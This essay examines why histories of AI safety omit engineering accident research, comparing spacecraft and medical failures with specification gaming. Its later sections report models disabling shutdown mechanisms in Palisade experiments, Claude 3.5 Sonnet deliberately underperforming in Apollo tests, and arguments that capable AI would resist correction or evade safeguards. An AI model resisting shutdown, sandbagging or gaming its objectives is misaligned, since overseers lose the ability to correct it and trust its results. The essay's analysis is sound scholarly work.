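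These failures, including the noughts and crosses example, come from recent AI experiments and hurt nobody. They still help Chivers explain misaligned goals better than the Therac-25 would have, because his programs did what their makers had asked in an unwanted way, whereas the Therac-25 had faulty code and no interlocks to make up for it. However, his choice of examples leaves out cases in which a computer killed someone, and the people who worked out why.

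*Our Final Invention* (2013), by the American documentary maker James Barrat, was one of the first popular books on the subject. It opens with a thought experiment about a supercomputer called the Busy Child, which makes itself 3 per cent more intelligent each time it rewrites its program and plots to escape from its makers. Barrat then argues that Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would not help, because they are too vague and keep producing disasters in Asimov's own stories. He asks, "Are Asimov's laws all we've got?" and answers that the situation is worse, because armed forces are already developing battlefield robots.

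Beyond Asimov's laws, engineers in 2013 had international standards for safety-critical software and several decades of practice in limiting what a dangerous machine can do. Those methods might be useless against the Busy Child, the superintelligence Barrat imagines in his opening chapter, but he does not discuss them there, even to reject them. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Barrat's book and two other books for the US Air Force's university press, Berke came closer to the older literature, pointing out that nobody needs to imagine a destructive superintelligence to see how hard it is to build safety into digital tools.

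Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has covered AI risk for years, published *A Field Guide to AI Safety* in the third issue of the magazine Asterisk in 2023. The essay surveys opinion and does not rely on interviews. Piper explains that she starts with Turing's 1951 prediction because some critics had called extinction risk a fringe idea, or a decoy to distract people from the harm that AI was already doing. She replies that the worry is about as old as computers and much older than the companies now building AI. Turing is the right starting point for that reply, and the history of industrial accidents would have been irrelevant to it.

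Piper's account of the present does touch on older engineering. She describes optimists who think alignment may turn out to be the same problem as getting a product's error rate low enough to sell it. People who study accidents have a good deal to say about relying on reliability in this way, since the Therac-25 worked nearly all the time and still killed patients. Piper doubts the optimists for other reasons, mainly that current training may teach systems to say what people want to hear. In her last comparison, she writes that nobody would let a plane take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. Aviation authorities learned that caution from decades of crashes and investigations, but Piper treats it as common sense.

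### Present failures and extinction in one book

Christian's book is the clearest example of popular writing that addresses both present harm and future catastrophe. His examples include programs that screened job applicants and were found to be biased against women, and programs that advise courts on bail and parole. He places these alongside "potentially existential risks" because in each case people have trained a machine on data and it has not done what they wanted. Christian told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that he had spent four years on the research. He interviewed people who worried about advanced AI, such as Amodei and Russell, and researchers who work on fairness and medicine.

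One of the medical cases is nearly an accident report. In the 1990s Rich Caruana helped build a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A colleague trained a simpler, readable model on the same data, and it contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home instead. Caruana assumed that the neural network had learned the same rule, along with others that nobody could read, and advised against using it. A system-safety engineer would recognise this as finding a hazard before it hurts anyone.

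Christian, however, writes the history of machines that learn, and he does not trace it back to safety engineers. According to SuperSummary's study guide, his prologue opens in 1935 with twelve-year-old Walter Pitts, who finds mistakes in a logic book in a Detroit library. Pitts later helped to devise the first mathematical model of a neural network. A review on W. W. Norton's page for *The Alignment Problem* connects the book's theme to Wiener's phrase about "the purpose put into the machine". Christian's focus on learning machines allows him to include a biased hiring program but would exclude the Therac-25, because a programmer wrote its software by hand.

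### Petrov in three accounts

Before writing *Army of None*, Scharre served as a US Army Ranger and worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons. The book opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight on clouds had triggered it. Scharre asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place.

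Khatchadourian's profile also mentions Petrov, because a meeting room at Bostrom's institute is named after him. A second room is named after Vasili Arkhipov, who talked his submarine captain out of a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis. Khatchadourian says that Petrov prevented a nuclear catastrophe but does not mention the computer that had nearly caused it. The rooms illustrate the mood he found at the institute, a sense that a few technical people working in obscurity might save the world. In *The Alignment Problem*, Christian uses the same night to introduce a chapter on uncertainty, and he does discuss the computer's fault. It had reported the false alarm with its highest level of confidence, and Christian explains why neural networks can report equally high confidence on inputs unlike any in their training data.

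After discussing Petrov, Scharre turns to fatal accidents. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and its operators, who had only moments to decide, trusted it. Scharre uses Perrow's theory of normal accidents to explain why such failures are likely to recur. He then tests the theory against a more encouraging example, the US Navy's Aegis system, which can defend a ship automatically, and visits the centre where its crews train. He concludes that very thorough training makes accidents rarer but cannot rule them out, which worries him most for weapons that nobody can call back.

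Scharre's *Army of None* discusses superintelligence late, after the chapters on military accidents, so it looks like an extreme case of a familiar problem. The book shows that a popular writer could find the accident literature, use its theory and still take Bostrom's concerns seriously. The comparison is imperfect, because Scharre was asking whether armies should let weapons choose their own targets, not writing a history of AI safety. That question led him to Patriot crews and military engineers, whereas a journalist who asks where the fear of superintelligence came from will end up interviewing Bostrom.

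### Whom the journalists asked

Journalists may tell the usual story because they got it from people in the field. When Barrat began, there were few others to ask. *Our Final Invention*, a Scientific American blog post about his book, said the argument had so far been confined mainly to science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". According to WXXI's radio programme *Connections with Evan Dawson*, Barrat sought out people who were creating AI and people with strong views on technology. Chivers got even closer to the people he wrote about. In *Book review*, a long-standing member of the community calls him a "quasi-outsider", and Aaronson expected critics to say that Chivers understood the Rationalists too well to be detached.

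Journalists also rely on one another. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Tom Ough (2025) tells the story of Bostrom's institute from its founding to its closure. Ough interviewed Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg for the chapter, which Bostrom has put on his own website. It covers the same Extropian origins as the *New Yorker* profile and quotes the profile's description of the teenage Bostrom's "euphoric insight" while reading German philosophy in a forest clearing. Like Khatchadourian, Ough retells Bostrom's fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl and explains how one chapter of an unfinished book grew into *Superintelligence*. This repetition has the same effect as the copying between insiders' timelines.

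Journalists did not speak only to insiders. Khatchadourian quotes many AI researchers, including Oren Etzioni and Edward Feigenbaum, who thought it was much too early to worry. He also quotes the technology writer Jaron Lanier, who said that the debate was really about religion. Etzioni said that much of his disagreement with Bostrom came down to time scales, so even the sceptics were arguing about when AI would arrive. The profile is more balanced than most, but it still omits earlier writing on automation accidents and quotes no professional accident investigators.

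Hostile writers provide a better test because they have no wish to please the field. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future. Its chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* opens with Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to help bring back his dead father. The review in Lawfare connects the book's subjects in a familiar sequence, from the philosophers who put the far future first to the Rationalists and Yudkowsky. Becker names largely the same predecessors as the field itself does, as do Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in their critical account, though his opinion of them differs from Chivers's.

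Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, draws on much wider sources. Hao interviewed about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees, Kenyan workers who had sorted disturbing text for the company, and Chileans campaigning against a data centre. She opens with the board's dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Her main historical comparison is with colonial empires that took other people's land and labour. She focuses mostly on harms caused by the business running as its owners intended, and accident research barely covers harms of that kind.

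Reliance on insiders therefore explains only part of the pattern. It helps explain the details that Khatchadourian, Chivers and Ough share, but Becker and Hao had no obligations to the field and did not make accident research central either. Insiders could also have pointed a reporter towards accidents. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares naming leaded petrol and Chernobyl among the catastrophic risks that people have ignored. But they offer Chernobyl as a warning against complacency, so a journalist who followed them would have found an example of ignored risk rather than a precursor to AI safety.

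### Stories about people

Another explanation is that popular writing needs characters. Khatchadourian describes Bostrom's vegetable smoothies and the ankle band with contact details for the facility that is due to freeze his body when he dies. Poole (2019), in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, called Chivers's book an account of how "personalities" such as Bostrom figured in the rise of the Rationalists. *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), a Marginal Revolution blog post, includes an extract in which Chivers sees a small but real chance that people will one day believe Yudkowsky and Bostrom saved the world. The kind of accident Perrow studied has no equivalent hero or villain, because it results from how the parts of a system interact.

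The two treatments of Petrov support this explanation. Khatchadourian and Scharre both knew of him, but Khatchadourian, who was writing a profile, described Petrov and left out the warning system that gave the false alarm. Even so, accident research also contains people a journalist could write about. The Therac-25 patient in Georgia whose technician did not believe her, for example, would make a strong opening scene.

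Chris Clearfield and András Tilcsik's popular book *Meltdown* (2018) builds on Perrow's work. Porchlight Books' review calls it "oddly enjoyable to read" and recounts how Perrow came to the subject. The commission on the Three Mile Island accident asked him for ten pages on the reliability of industry. He gave them forty, and argued that the system, not the operators, had caused the accident. This story makes the sociologist as good a character as most, so writers' need for characters explains why they turn to biography but not whose biography they choose to write.

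Popular accounts of AI safety compare AI to the atomic bomb rather than to reactor accidents such as Three Mile Island. Barrat writes that with advanced AI "we're in the 1930s", meaning the years before nuclear fission. Russell told Khatchadourian about Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy in 1933 as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction the next day. The issue of *Asterisk* that carried Piper's essay had one article on how badly experts predicted the Soviet bomb and another on nuclear non-proliferation. Most of these writers expected the worst harm from AI to come from systems that work extremely well, which may be why they chose the bomb, which is dangerous when it works, over a reactor, which is dangerous when it fails.

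Barrat has since used an automation accident too, the "flash crash" of May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped send share prices plunging within minutes. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, which presents the ideas in his later book of that name, he treats the crash as a warning about weapons that could escalate a conflict faster than people can step in. Scharre had drawn the same parallel in 2018 and asked what had prevented a repeat on the stock market. Regulators had installed circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. He worried that armies have no referee who could call a similar halt in a war.

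## The argument that alignment is a different problem from preventing accidents

Stock exchange circuit breakers work partly because trading programs cannot switch them off. Many people in AI safety expect that a capable enough AI system could get around such a safeguard, and might have a reason to try. If they are right, alignment may differ enough from accident prevention that historians of the field could fairly leave accident research out. None of the histories makes this argument at any length. Its strongest version comes from two essays about what the field should work on, one by Yudkowsky and one by Nate Soares of MIRI.

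### Soares's Moon rocket

In MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), Soares divides research on making AI safe into three kinds. Safety engineering keeps the risks of a system acceptably low. Target selection means deciding what to use a powerful AI system for. Alignment theory, MIRI's speciality, is the study of how to direct such a system towards a chosen goal at all.

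To explain the division, Soares imagines a civilisation that learned to fly before it discovered calculus or worked out how planets and moons move. To send people to the Moon, its engineers first need a rocket that goes up and does not explode. Safety engineers choose materials that can survive the launch with a margin to spare, and design an escape system and life support. Other people build telescopes and pick a landing site. Even if all of this goes well, the crew could still miss the Moon, because a rocket aimed straight at it will not get there. Someone has to plot a curved path between two bodies in space, but this civilisation only has tools for straight lines.

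Soares calls the missing work rocket alignment. Its first researchers would have to simplify the problem until they could make progress, perhaps by asking how to fire a cannonball so that it orbits a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. People who cannot answer that question are not ready to attempt the Moon, though a working engineer might find it silly because nobody plans to fire a rocket out of a cannon or wants to circle the Earth. Soares adds that the danger is that the route everyone thought led to the Moon leads somewhere else, not that a pilot adds up vectors too slowly in mid-flight.

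In AI, Soares's safety engineers would make software easier to inspect, help it fail gracefully on hostile inputs, and build warning systems for operators. MIRI worked on more basic questions, such as how to describe a reasoner that has not had time to work out everything its beliefs imply. Soares suggested a first benchmark, which was whether anyone could program an extremely powerful computer, with an automated factory and plenty of money, to reliably pursue one simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. He thought that learning to direct a system toward any chosen goal with confidence was the larger part of the problem, and that choosing the exact goal would then be easier.

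Soares called safety engineering "indispensable", but he considered it part of engineering rather than a discipline of its own. He thought engineers could not separate it from the work of making AI more capable, just as people who build spacecraft design failsafes as an ordinary part of their jobs. This view fits the histories rather well. If Soares is right, safety engineering belongs in the history of engineering, and a history of alignment can start with the people who asked what goals AI would pursue.

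Soares's claim about disciplines is doubtful, though. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) presents system safety as a response to the failure of ordinary engineering to make things safe. Between 1952 and 1966, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. It blamed most of these accidents on pilots. Some engineers had argued in the 1950s that safety had to be designed in, like structural strength, but the Air Force did not take them seriously until its liquid-fuelled missiles, which had no pilots to blame, kept blowing up. It then set up system-safety programmes, and by the time Soares wrote, the discipline had decades of methods and case studies.

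Soares also had a practical reason for favouring theory. Smarter-than-human AI might be decades away and might not resemble existing software, so nobody could tell which safety engineering would help. In the comments on the online copy of MIRI's essay, one reader compared such research to tenth-century Chinese philosophers trying to make the Saturn V safe using what they knew about fire arrows. Another replied that MIRI's work was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which would be hard but much easier than doing the Saturn V's safety engineering so far ahead. In 2015 that was a reasonable argument for studying mathematics before Perrow's work on accidents. It is weaker now that companies can test the systems that worry them. It was also always an argument about research priorities, and historians need not use those priorities to decide whom to include.

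### Technical and philosophical failure

Several years earlier, Yudkowsky (2008) had drawn a different line in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, sorting the ways of failing to build a friendly AI into two loose categories. In a technical failure, the builders misunderstand their own code, and the AI does not work the way they think it does. In a philosophical failure, they try to build the wrong thing, so even success would not help anyone. His example of a philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism, or any other political system its programmers favour. They would have chosen the system as a means to human happiness, but the AI could not abandon it if people turned out to be miserable.

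He illustrated technical failure with a story that he warned might be apocryphal. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it correctly sorted all 100 photographs they had held back for testing. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

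Yudkowsky thought that a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard could go wrong in the same way. Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building that recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Such a machine might behave well while its makers were still smarter than it. With enough power, it might cover the galaxy in tiny pictures of smiling faces, if its network classed these with happy people. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to obtain rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. He also found it odd to imagine a machine that was brilliant in general but absurdly stupid about faces. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would not be making a mistake by its own standards, because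 the AI is the code itself and is not given that code to check against what the programmers meant.

The distinction supports the histories less than one might expect, because Yudkowsky's technical failure is a program that runs exactly as written but does something its programmers did not foresee, and this describes many accidents in Leveson's books. He also said that the two categories can overlap and that the border between them is thin. His examples differ from those accidents in what can happen after the mistake. Engineers could retrain the tank network, but a superhuman AI might resist correction, and Yudkowsky expected it to succeed.

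### How the two problems might differ

Together, these essays suggest several differences between alignment and accident prevention. One is that an ordinary machine causes harm by failing to do its job, while a misaligned one causes harm by doing the wrong job well. Improving an ordinary machine, such as a car's brakes, therefore makes it safer, but improving a planner with the wrong goal makes it more likely to reach that goal.

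However, competent pursuit of a wrong goal is only part of what worried MIRI. A commenter on MIRI's essay who described its researchers' views wrote that a system reliably pursuing a known, plainly inhumane goal was a "very small minority" of the disasters they had in mind. The commenter listed others. Developers might not understand how a system represents its goals, so they could only guess at those goals and adjust them indirectly. A system might be safe at first and become unsafe when it or its surroundings changed. Goal-directed behaviour might also emerge unnoticed from interactions between several AI systems, a concern that resembles Perrow's account of accidents except for the goal-directedness.

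The most important proposed difference is that a capable system may work around its safeguards, whereas a hazard such as radiation or steam pressure is passive. Burden and colleagues explain the reasoning with Bostrom's imaginary machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. People who saw it turning the Earth into a factory would try to shut it down. Shutdown would mean fewer paperclips, so the machine would have a reason to stop them, even though nobody told it to defend itself. The same holds for almost any other goal, because a machine can't pursue its goal while switched off.

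Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study one crash after another, but no one would survive to investigate an extinction caused by AI. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky wrote that people "may have to get it right the first time" they build something smarter than themselves. He thought this should terrify anyone who knew how rarely things in AI work on the first try.

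But safety engineers also try to prevent accidents before they happen. Designers of nuclear weapons, for example, have never planned to learn about accidental detonation by trial and error. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from system-safety researchers at MIT, grants that people usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of them. Its examples include plugs shaped so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

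Yudkowsky's own 2008 chapter contains a good example of getting something dangerous right the first time, although he used it to argue that an AI's intelligence could increase suddenly. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by piling up layers of uranium and graphite. Fermi had calculated that the pile would sustain a chain reaction between layers 56 and 57. The team padlocked the control rods in place overnight, then drew out the last one in small steps, checking the readings against Fermi's predictions. An automatic emergency rod shut the pile down once during the process. The team had an accurate theory, a way of approaching the danger gradually, and a safeguard that the reaction could not disable. Alignment researchers think they lack such a theory, and fear they will also lose the gradual approach and the reliable safeguard. Having only one chance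 is therefore not unique to AI, but it is much worse when the safeguards may fail.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

The main objection to this argument is that engineers have long studied machines that did exactly what people told them to do. In September 1999, for example, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter missed its intended path, entered the atmosphere too low and was lost. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* explains that the contractor, Lockheed Martin, had supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric ones. NASA knew all the calculus and celestial mechanics that Soares's imaginary civilisation lacked. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* adds that the data began to look wrong within about a week of the navigators starting to use the files, but they kept trusting the software without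 checking it by hand. Soares could fairly reply that the theory still had to come first, but once people had it, hitting the target depended on how well two organisations communicated.

Leveson's general argument builds on the difference between reliability and safety. When parts that all meet their specifications interact to cause harm, she calls the result a component interaction accident. *Engineering a Safer World* also separates a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison its neighbours. It can make chemicals reliably while leaking toxins every day. An engineer could describe Bostrom's paperclip machine as a system with a mission and no constraints.

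Specifications go wrong partly because the people who write software are seldom experts in what it controls. When an expert on autopilots tells a programmer what an autopilot should do, some information gets lost. Leveson and Turner blamed requirements for most computer-related accidents, and in a later book Leveson blamed them for nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years. She cites Robyn Lutz's analysis of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the craft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software would interact with the rest of the system.

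Leveson also borrows a definition under which a specification is complete if it distinguishes the behaviour people want from that of any undesired program somebody might design. An alignment researcher could use this definition unchanged. In her view the worst trouble comes when people have not worked out which behaviour they want from the software and which they need to rule out, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls philosophical failure. On this view, a wrongly specified goal is a requirements error, so a history of alignment that leaves out requirements errors is missing a large part of its subject.

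### A Mars lander and a racing boat

The resemblance is easier to judge in particular cases. The Mars Polar Lander was lost when it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. It was not built to send data during its descent, so investigators had to infer what had happened. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, still expresses little doubt that the engines shut down too early.

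Leveson reconstructs the likely sequence. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the programmers did not allow for it. The software apparently registered the false signal as a landing. When it began to use the sensor data at 40 metres, it cut the engines, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second. Young told Congress that miswired sensors had hidden the problem in an earlier test.

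*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, published in 2016 by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. Players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the program to get as many points as it could, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

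Somebody used a voltage as a proxy for landing in the lander's case, and points as a proxy for winning in the boat's. The lander's software and the boat's program both met their specifications but produced results that nobody wanted. Leveson's diagnosis fits both cases, and so does her remedy of writing down the missing constraint.

That remedy would have worked for the lander but might not have worked for the boat. A rule telling the lander to ignore its leg sensors above 40 metres would have removed this hazard for good, because the software would not have searched for another way to turn off the engines. If the researchers had closed the lagoon and retrained the boat, training would have favoured whatever scored highest under the new rules, which might have been good racing or another trick. Burden and colleagues imagine telling the paperclip machine to make exactly one million paperclips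 and then stop. The machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for recounting them.

The two cases also differed in what people knew beforehand. People on the Mars project knew that the sensors gave false signals, and according to Leveson the software was supposed to protect against a premature touchdown signal, but this knowledge did not reach the programmers in a usable form. Clark and Amodei could hardly have passed on a warning about the lagoon, because nobody had thought of that strategy until the program found it.

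A medical program described by Kroll and colleagues falls between the lander and the boat. To select patients who needed extra care, its developers used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of illness. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients' care for equivalent conditions, so the program consistently underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had explicitly worried about bias. An alignment researcher would say that the program, which had learned from data, had the wrong objective, but it did not exploit the measure or act to raise its own score. An ordinary requirements analysis could have caught the problem.

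### Whether ordinary hazards search

The best reply to Leveson's objection is that training can select for strategies that exploit gaps in the constraints people set, while ordinary hazards involve no such selection. Suppose a system has a million possible strategies, ten of which each exploit a different gap in its instructions and score higher than any honest strategy. If it picks one at random, the chance that it picks an exploit is 1 in 100,000, and closing nine of the gaps cuts that to 1 in a million. But a training process that always finds the highest-scoring strategy will pick an exploit both before and after the repair. Real training is less thorough, but it also favors high-scoring strategies, and better training favors them more strongly. The usual safety calculation, in which each extra barrier divides the risk, assumes that hazards are not selected for getting past the barriers.

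This reply works for leg sensors but is less convincing for companies. Leveson draws on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who argued that organisations under pressure to save money move steadily towards the limits of safe operation. People look for cheaper and faster ways to work, and they use up whatever margin the safety rules leave. In Leveson's account, this movement is "an optimization process depending on search strategies" rather than random, so managers could predict and perhaps control it.

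The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer had gone to the wheelhouse before departure to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice, and the captain had no indicator light to tell him whether the doors were shut. The designers had left the car deck undivided so that vehicles could drive on and off easily, which let the water spread. Each of these choices saved time or money, and the people who made them could not see how they would combine.

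The boat in the lagoon resembles the ferry company more than the Mars lander. Both the boat and the company were getting more of something that somebody had decided to measure, and the fire and the sinking were unintended side effects. Accident researchers therefore did study a kind of search, and anyone writing about AI systems that game their objectives could learn from Rasmussen.

Rasmussen's account doesn't include a machine that understands a safeguard and acts to defeat it. The nearest equivalents are people, such as a worker who props open a safety gate or a burglar who studies an alarm. Computer-security engineers have always dealt with opponents who search for weaknesses, but those opponents usually want to break into the system or misuse it. In the alignment case, the opponent would be the component that people rely on to do the work.

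This possibility also poses a problem for the system-safety approach to AI. Dobbe observes that a model's training objective lumps many dangerous situations together without describing any of them, and that building firm constraints into trained systems is notoriously hard. He therefore recommends expecting the model to fail and putting protection around it, including fail-safes that take over when it does. This is sensible advice for a model that makes mistakes, but someone applying it to a very capable model would also need to know whether the model could detect the fail-safe.

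### Christiano's cascade

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes a scenario of spreading automation failures that involves both alignment and accidents. Burden and colleagues quote the scenario as an example of failed alignment. Christiano supposes that developers produce AI systems by trying many versions and keeping those that perform well. Some of these systems might come to seek influence for its own sake. Behaving helpfully would be a good way to get it, so they would pass the tests and people would give them more to do. Eventually society would depend on such systems so heavily that it could not recover from what he calls a "correlated automation failure".

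In this scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off malfunctions that spread from system to system. Systems that seek influence also change their behaviour, but not because they malfunction. They had cooperated because it was to their advantage, and in the confusion, taking control of whatever they can may serve them better. From outside, a factory that has stopped following its managers' instructions might look the same in either case.

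Safety engineers would recognise the breakdowns, since copies of one AI model share their flaws just as redundant copies of any program do. Keeping manual controls, leaving slack between systems and using several different designs would slow such a cascade. These measures would also help against the influence-seekers, because Christiano's catastrophe depends on society having already lost the ability to run things without its machines. But they would not reveal which systems were only pretending to cooperate. That requires a way to find out what a system is aiming at, which accident research offers little help with.

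### Evidence from recent models

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that machines would work around their safeguards, and researchers have since seen something similar in the laboratory. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research gave AI models a series of simple tasks and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish.

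Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried a version of the shutdown experiment and reached a more mundane explanation than a model defending itself like the paperclip machine. Their model had been told to complete the tasks and seemed to treat the shutdown as an obstacle. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, it stopped interfering. Leveson gives a similar example. The doors of an automatic train must stay closed unless it has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency, so an engineer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. The behavior in the shutdown experiment looks partly like the result of not deciding which instruction took priority.

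A badly written requirement may explain why a model had a reason to get round its off switch, but the difference remains that the model can find and disable the switch, which makes the mistake harder to contain. Train doors with conflicting rules may jam, but they do not rewrite the emergency system. Schlatter and colleagues also saw some models interfere with shutdown after explicit instructions not to.

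*Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave several models multiplication problems. In one version, the models read in a file during the task that a high score would lead developers to remove the models' arithmetic skills. In another, they had a reason to do well. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only about a third of the answers right in the first version and nearly all of them right in the second.

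This is hard to describe as unreliability, because the model could do the arithmetic but got it wrong when the file contained a reason to. The researchers had planted that reason, so the result falls far short of showing a machine scheming to take over. It still differs from a component failure, because a leg sensor's readings do not get worse when engineers plan to replace any sensor that performs well.

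Accident researchers have already seen this behaviour in people. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations in which employees keep bad news to themselves, such as Silicon Valley Bank. A test by its risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Rising rates helped bring it down about two and a half years later. Safety engineers deal with such concealment by protecting people who report problems and by having someone independent check the work. Independent checks could also help with an AI model, though the checker would need a way to tell what the model could have done if it had tried.

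Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately underperformed on tests even when the researchers' instructions gave it no goal. Meinke and colleagues suggest that it did so to stay useful to people, an aim it had acquired in training. An alignment researcher could call this a goal that its developers never intended in that form, while Leveson could call it a requirements error if nobody had made clear that honest test results come first.

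## The argument that the chosen ancestry serves the community's identity

Researchers can describe the same test result as misalignment or as a requirements error, and their choice probably depends in part on whom they read and work with. A sociological explanation for why histories of AI safety leave out accident research builds on this observation. On this view, people in AI safety trace their field from Butler to Bostrom because it lets them see themselves as heirs to a few thinkers who noticed a great danger before anyone else did. If the history began with accidents involving radiotherapy machines and reactor control rooms, they would be late arrivals in a field that others had established.

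Two academic studies of the community appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who suspect that a small group of industrialists limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Neither of the two studies was designed to explain the absence of accident research, so their evidence bears on it only indirectly.

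### A community and its practices

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues wrote the more descriptive of the two, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and ask how its members keep it going. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their work as an ethnography, for which they observed web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

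Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the debates on online forums. Those debates persuade the student to take a job building language models, and in the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues analyse four of the community's practices: forums and career advisers draw people in, forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive, researchers write papers for one another, and prizes reward work on questions the community already cares about. They argue that these practices reinforce each other, and that members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the community's ideas with them.

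Their account of the field's origins begins in the early 2000s and follows the ideas of existential risk, AI safety, and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. They also stress longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously in ethics. Their account covers funding too, including the fortune that Sam Bankman-Fried committed to such causes in 2022, before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

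All this is good evidence that AI safety can pass a shared history on to newcomers. It is weaker evidence about why that history includes what it does, because most lively specialties would fit the same description. Contributors to the RISKS Digest, for example, also shared a forum, a moderator and convictions. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out neighbouring communities, including the AI ethics researchers who study present harms, so they could not find out whom the AI safety community had excluded. They had a second project under way on how alignment researchers work, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they were based. Research of that kind might reveal more about what people in the field read.

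Ahmed's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) is more openly critical. She contrasts the idea of safety at the British government's first AI Safety Summit with the errors of AI systems that have deprived people of state benefits or asylum. These neglected harms are all recent, and none comes from the decades of accidents that Leveson and Perrow studied.

### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

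In the other study, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they trace the values behind this goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

Torres set out the steps in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru. The first eugenicists tried to change populations by influencing who had children. Some of them wondered why they should stop at improving humanity when they might create something superior to it, and this idea became transhumanism. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter people directly, and talk of nanotechnology and AI followed. Modern transhumanism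 emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the Extropians were its first organised movement.

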